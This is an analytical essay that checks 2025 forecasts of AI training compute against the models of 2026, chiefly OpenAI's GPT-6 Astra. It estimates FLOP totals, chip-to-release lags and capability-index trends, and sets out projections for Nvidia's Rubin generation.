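Four forecasts from before the outcome can be checked against the models of 2026:

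- Nesov wrote that companies were already building 1-gigawatt training systems, and that their effect would be visible in late 2026. He thought such a system could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, around 60 times the compute of the models then in use.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that GPT-6 would follow GPT-5 sooner than GPT-5 had followed GPT-4.
- In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.
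- Josh You told Transformer that autumn that he expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

Epoch AI hedged its forecast the most, warning that high-quality text and practice tasks for reinforcement learning might be scarcer than it thought, and that a return to the old growth rate might not last long.

### Abilene and GPT-6 Astra

Oracle, which supplies the computing at OpenAI's Abilene site, began delivering GB200 racks there in June 2025. OpenAI said in July that it was already running early training work on them. On 12 March 2026, Altman told an infrastructure conference in Washington that OpenAI was training a model at the first Abilene site, and that he thought the model would be the best in the world, "hopefully by a lot".

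He didn't name the model. He may have meant GPT-5.5, which finished training that month and came out on 23 April. GPT-6 Astra fits better, because OpenAI has confirmed that it trained Astra in Texas, and one outside timeline puts its pretraining at about January to July 2026.

OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September. It described the model as its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Aidan Clark, a research vice-president, said at the launch briefing that OpenAI had used that many chips for pretraining, 第一财经 reported. This matters because a company could also use a record amount of training compute by doing far more reinforcement learning on a small model.

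In a congratulatory post reprinted in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, Jensen Huang identified the chips as Grace Blackwells in 72-chip racks and added that 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next". PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) mistook the 100,000 GPUs for racks. At about 140 kilowatts each, 100,000 racks would draw 14 gigawatts, more than ten times the power planned for the whole site.

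OpenAI gave the number of chips but no FLOP total. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at 90 to 120 days and its cost at $500 million to $1 billion. The cost is the number of chips multiplied by the hours and a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, so it is not an independent check on the length. The table uses run lengths of 90 days, 120 days and the six months in the outside timeline, with the same utilization as the earlier estimates (40% in 16-bit arithmetic and 35% in 8-bit).

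| Length of run | FLOP, 16-bit | Relative to GPT-4 | FLOP, 8-bit | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 37× | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 65× |
| 120 days | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 49× | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 86× |
| 180 days | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 74× | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 130× |

Astra used roughly 4 to 13 times as much compute as the best guess for GPT-4.5. So scale did come back, but somewhat below the old trend of 4- to 5-fold growth a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have reached between 2.6 × 10²⁷ and 5.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the time Astra was announced, 1,269 days after GPT-4. Of the estimates in the table, only the one for the longest run in 8-bit reaches the bottom of that range. Together, they imply growth of 2.8- to 4.1-fold a year since GPT-4.

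Astra also used only about a quarter of the 400,000 chips planned for Abilene in 2026. If GPT-4.5's run was at the top of Epoch AI's range, the number of chips hardly grew, and nearly all the gain came from the faster chip, a longer run and any switch to 8-bit numbers.

### GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos and Gemini 4

The other large models of 2026 are much harder to measure. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as "a new pre-train" that combined about two years of research. OpenAI had therefore gone back to pretraining a new base model some months before Astra's release, but it didn't publish the size of the run.

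Brockman called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" in an interview quoted by PC Gamer, so GPT-5.5 was trained on no more than 100,000 GPUs. Before Astra's release, Nesov thought GPT-5.5 might have reached 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By his arithmetic, 100,000 H100s would reach only 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, so reaching his figure would have taken either Blackwell chips or about six months of training.

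Nesov gives the same 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a few months after Claude Mythos Preview. He guessed that a leading AI company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of its own computing capacity at the end of 2025 and could spare 300 megawatts for pretraining. That would power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which would do 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months of 8-bit training at 40% of peak. The figure is an estimate of what Anthropic could have done, and 16-bit training would halve it. It doesn't distinguish Mythos 5 from Mythos Preview, whose size is also unknown.

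If Nesov is roughly right, Anthropic reached about the same scale as Astra without any Blackwell chips. The wait would then have been for large clusters in general, and Nvidia's release dates would explain only part of it.

Google's releases are a poor test of Blackwell's effect because Google trains its models on its own TPUs. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, with restricted access at first, and the model's training compute isn't publicly known. Google's supply of chips was growing fast. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of its research on hardware, Somala and You estimate that Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined speed equal to 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's. Most of those chips would have arrived too late to train Argon.

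### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: GPT-6 probably above GPT-4.5's compute | OpenAI's largest run, perhaps 4 to 13 times GPT-4.5 | Right |
| Altman: GPT-6 sooner after GPT-5 than GPT-5 after GPT-4 | 392 days, compared with 877 | Right |
| You: no new 10²⁷ FLOP pretraining run until 2027 | Astra at 0.8 to 2.7 × 10²⁷, Mythos 5 perhaps at 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Probably wrong by some months |
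| Nesov: effect of 1-gigawatt systems visible in late 2026 | Astra trained on about 0.2 to 0.3 gigawatts | Probably late |

Altman's forecast was the least risky of the four because he could choose the model's name. The Information reported at the start of August 2026 that OpenAI hadn't yet decided whether to call Astra GPT-6 or something like GPT-5.7. If OpenAI had chosen the second, his forecast would still be open, even with the same model on sale. The steps in compute are a better measure. GPT-4.5 came 716 days after GPT-4, and Astra, a step of similar size, came 553 days after GPT-4.5.

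If You's forecast failed, it failed narrowly. Only one estimate in the table above, the 90-day run in 16-bit, is below 10²⁷ FLOP. His more general expectation that the next order of magnitude would take a while was sound.

Nesov expected the 1-gigawatt systems too early. Astra's 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,400 racks, which draw around 195 megawatts, or 290 with Infobae's factor of 1.5 for cooling and other equipment. By the same method, the 400,000 GPUs that Huang mentioned would draw nearly 1.2 gigawatts. Huang gave no date for a training run on them. Even if one had begun the week Astra came out, three or four months of training plus testing would push the model's release into 2027. Nesov also moved the first 1-gigawatt run to 2027 in later projections.

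His argument about serving held up better. He had expected enough GB200 racks to serve a very large flagship between spring and autumn 2026, and OpenAI released Astra in that period. It costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $75 and $150 for GPT-4.5. According to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), OpenAI also offers a version that runs on Blackwell chips and writes up to eight times as fast.

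Nesov's account predicts that a larger run will lead to a cheaper model once the racks are in place. But other things were also making models cheaper to run, and OpenAI hasn't said how many parameters Astra has. It may have put most of the extra compute into training on more text.

The racks themselves probably contributed to the delay at Abilene. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer said he had heard that a difficult start with Nvidia's hardware had made it harder to get very large models out in time, though it seemed to be working now. Brockman answered "Yes, yes." He may have been agreeing mainly with the last part, but he also said that setting up infrastructure for new hardware takes many months and sometimes a year. OpenAI had its first racks in June 2025, so if it began pretraining Astra between January and April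 2026, it started seven to ten months after they arrived.

### Blackwell broke the three-year pattern

In the first three cases, about three years passed between a chip's announcement and its flagship model, and that lag had looked like the steadiest guide available. Astra is a fourth case.

| Chip | Flagship | Announcement to release | First volume shipments to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | GPT-3 | 1,114 days | about 33 months |
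| A100 | GPT-4 | 1,034 days | about 34 months |
| H100 | GPT-4.5 | 1,073 days | about 28 months |
| Blackwell | GPT-6 Astra | 899 days | about 21 months |

If the lag after Blackwell's announcement had matched the earlier ones, its flagship would have come out between mid-January and early April 2027. Astra came out four and a half to seven months before that. Applying the previous section's method to the first three lags gives an 80% range of 990 to 1,164 days, and Astra's lag was shorter than that. Axios reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, so the lag could have been shorter still.

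The three-year rule can hardly fail if forecasters can choose which model to count afterwards. A supporter could reject Astra and count a model trained on all 400,000 chips OpenAI planned for Abilene, which might well appear in early 2027, as the rule predicts. Someone else could count GPT-5.5, if OpenAI trained it on Blackwells, and get a lag of 766 days.

The shorter wait after shipments is easier to explain. OpenAI's preparation time had already fallen between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and the company had far more money by 2026. It also started with part of the site without waiting for the rest.

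### Capability rose at the same rate

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not climb noticeably faster once larger training runs resumed, though one might expect them to if larger runs drive progress. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Just before Astra came out, Epoch AI estimated that the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the gain between GPT-5 and Astra would have been 15 points instead of 17, a difference too small to read much into.

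Growth on the index had sped up earlier. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, though the training compute of the leading models barely changed for most of that time. Reasoning models appeared in the same months. So the index has not followed pretraining scale closely in either direction.

This counts against the expectation of a leap from the new clusters, but it doesn't show that the extra compute was wasted. OpenAI released six models between GPT-5 and Astra, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and each delivered part of the gain that a single release after a long gap would have shown all at once. The best score also comes from whichever company is ahead, and the companies open their clusters at different times.

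A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how the index would have moved without larger pretraining runs. Gains from reasoning training may have been running out in 2026, as Epoch AI had expected, and the larger runs may have made up for the loss. Or reasoning training may have kept adding 14 points a year by itself, while scale added almost nothing. The index would have followed the same straight line in either case.

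Comparisons between companies don't help much either. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* cites tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra scored slightly below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra cost less to run on those tests than Fable 5.1, but 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's largest run had not given it a clear lead, but we can't infer much about the return on compute from that without knowing what Anthropic spent on Fable 5.1.

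### Can 2026 separate the explanations?

The return of large runs counts most heavily against the claim that they were no longer worth paying for. Lockwood expected the owners of giant clusters to use them to train moderately sized models in days. Instead, OpenAI spent months pretraining one model on more than 100,000 GPUs, and its supplier was already talking about four times as many. OpenAI may have been wrong to do this, but it already knew how GPT-4.5 had turned out.

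It is much harder to choose between the schedule explanation and the one in which developers had better uses for their chips. Both predicted larger runs in 2026, either because Abilene opened or because post-training had become expensive. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the rapid growth of post-training to last not much more than a year, and Astra came out almost exactly a year later. Because both changes happened at about the same time, Astra's release date alone isn't enough to choose between the explanations.

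xAI's use of its 200,000 chips in Memphis is some evidence that the size of training runs was a choice. It had the chips by early 2025, and Nesov assumes a system of that size for the models of 2026. Some people claim that xAI used them for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but Transformer called this dubious and said that other estimates were closer to 10²⁶. If the lower estimates are right, at least one company could have trained at the 2026 scale about a year earlier but used its chips for something else.

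OpenAI's case points more towards hardware. Brockman's remarks and the months between the first racks and Astra's run fit the reports of unreliable GB200 systems in 2025. But OpenAI was also using its older chips for the reasoning work behind GPT-5 over the same months, so the two explanations overlap even here.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together for the model's abilities. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to give the same post-training to a smaller base model and publish both sets of scores. Even then, the usual definition of training compute would leave out the compute used by models that supervised the training. Axios reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training.

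### Rubin

Rubin, the chip generation after Blackwell, allows a cleaner test of the schedule because the forecasts can be written down now. Nvidia began shipping it in August 2026. If a flagship run starts the usual two years after first shipments, it would begin in August 2028, and the model would be released around early 2029. If OpenAI or a rival instead matches Blackwell's 21 months from shipment to release, the model would appear in May 2028. At the H100's 28 months, it would appear in December 2028.

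Nesov expects a longer wait for a model pretrained on Rubin. He assumes three months of 8-bit training at 40% of peak speed when projecting the largest pretraining run behind each year's models.

| Year of model | Pretraining compute | Growth on previous year | Power used for the run | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | – | 0.3 GW | H100 or Trainium 2 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 4.6× | 1 GW | Blackwell or Trainium 2 |
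| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3× | 3 GW | possibly still Blackwell |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4× | 5 GW | Rubin |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1.25× | 7 GW | Rubin |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.2× | 11 GW | Feynman, the generation after Rubin |

In this account, developers would first use Rubin to serve the models of 2027 and 2028. A Rubin rack can read its memory much faster than a Blackwell rack, and the later Rubin Ultra racks will have several times as much memory, so developers would serve customers on the newest machines and pretrain on the older ones. The first flagship pretrained on Rubin would arrive in 2029. Nesov had earlier thought that developers might begin training on Rubin in 2027, so he too has moved to a later date.

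The 2027 row is the first we can check. A run on 400,000 Blackwells for 90 to 120 days would do 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit numbers, or 5 to 7 × 10²⁷ in 8-bit, which is close to his figure of 6 × 10²⁷. If OpenAI has that cluster running and no model trained with about that much compute appears by the end of 2027, a lack of hardware will be a weak explanation.

Growth after 2029 is more speculative because it depends on how much money investors provide. Nesov's figure for 2030 is well within the range of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gives for campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, but it is only about a third of what 4-fold annual growth from his 2026 figure would produce. Chip supply also suggests a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's summary of their work, Juniewicz and You found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter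 had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With that supply, training runs can grow 4-fold a year only if they use a larger share of the chips or last longer.

The preparation stage could get shorter in the meantime. Harris quotes Philippe Tillet, who leads OpenAI's work on running its models, as saying that the models have become "exceptionally good at programming Blackwell and Rubin GPUs". The quote comes from Nvidia's own blog and concerns software for running models. If the same skill carries over to training software, OpenAI might lose fewer months on Rubin than it did on its first GB200 racks. But Brockman told Stratechery that AI always takes a little longer than expected to become good enough at this sort of work, and writing code faster would not fix hardware faults such as bad cables.
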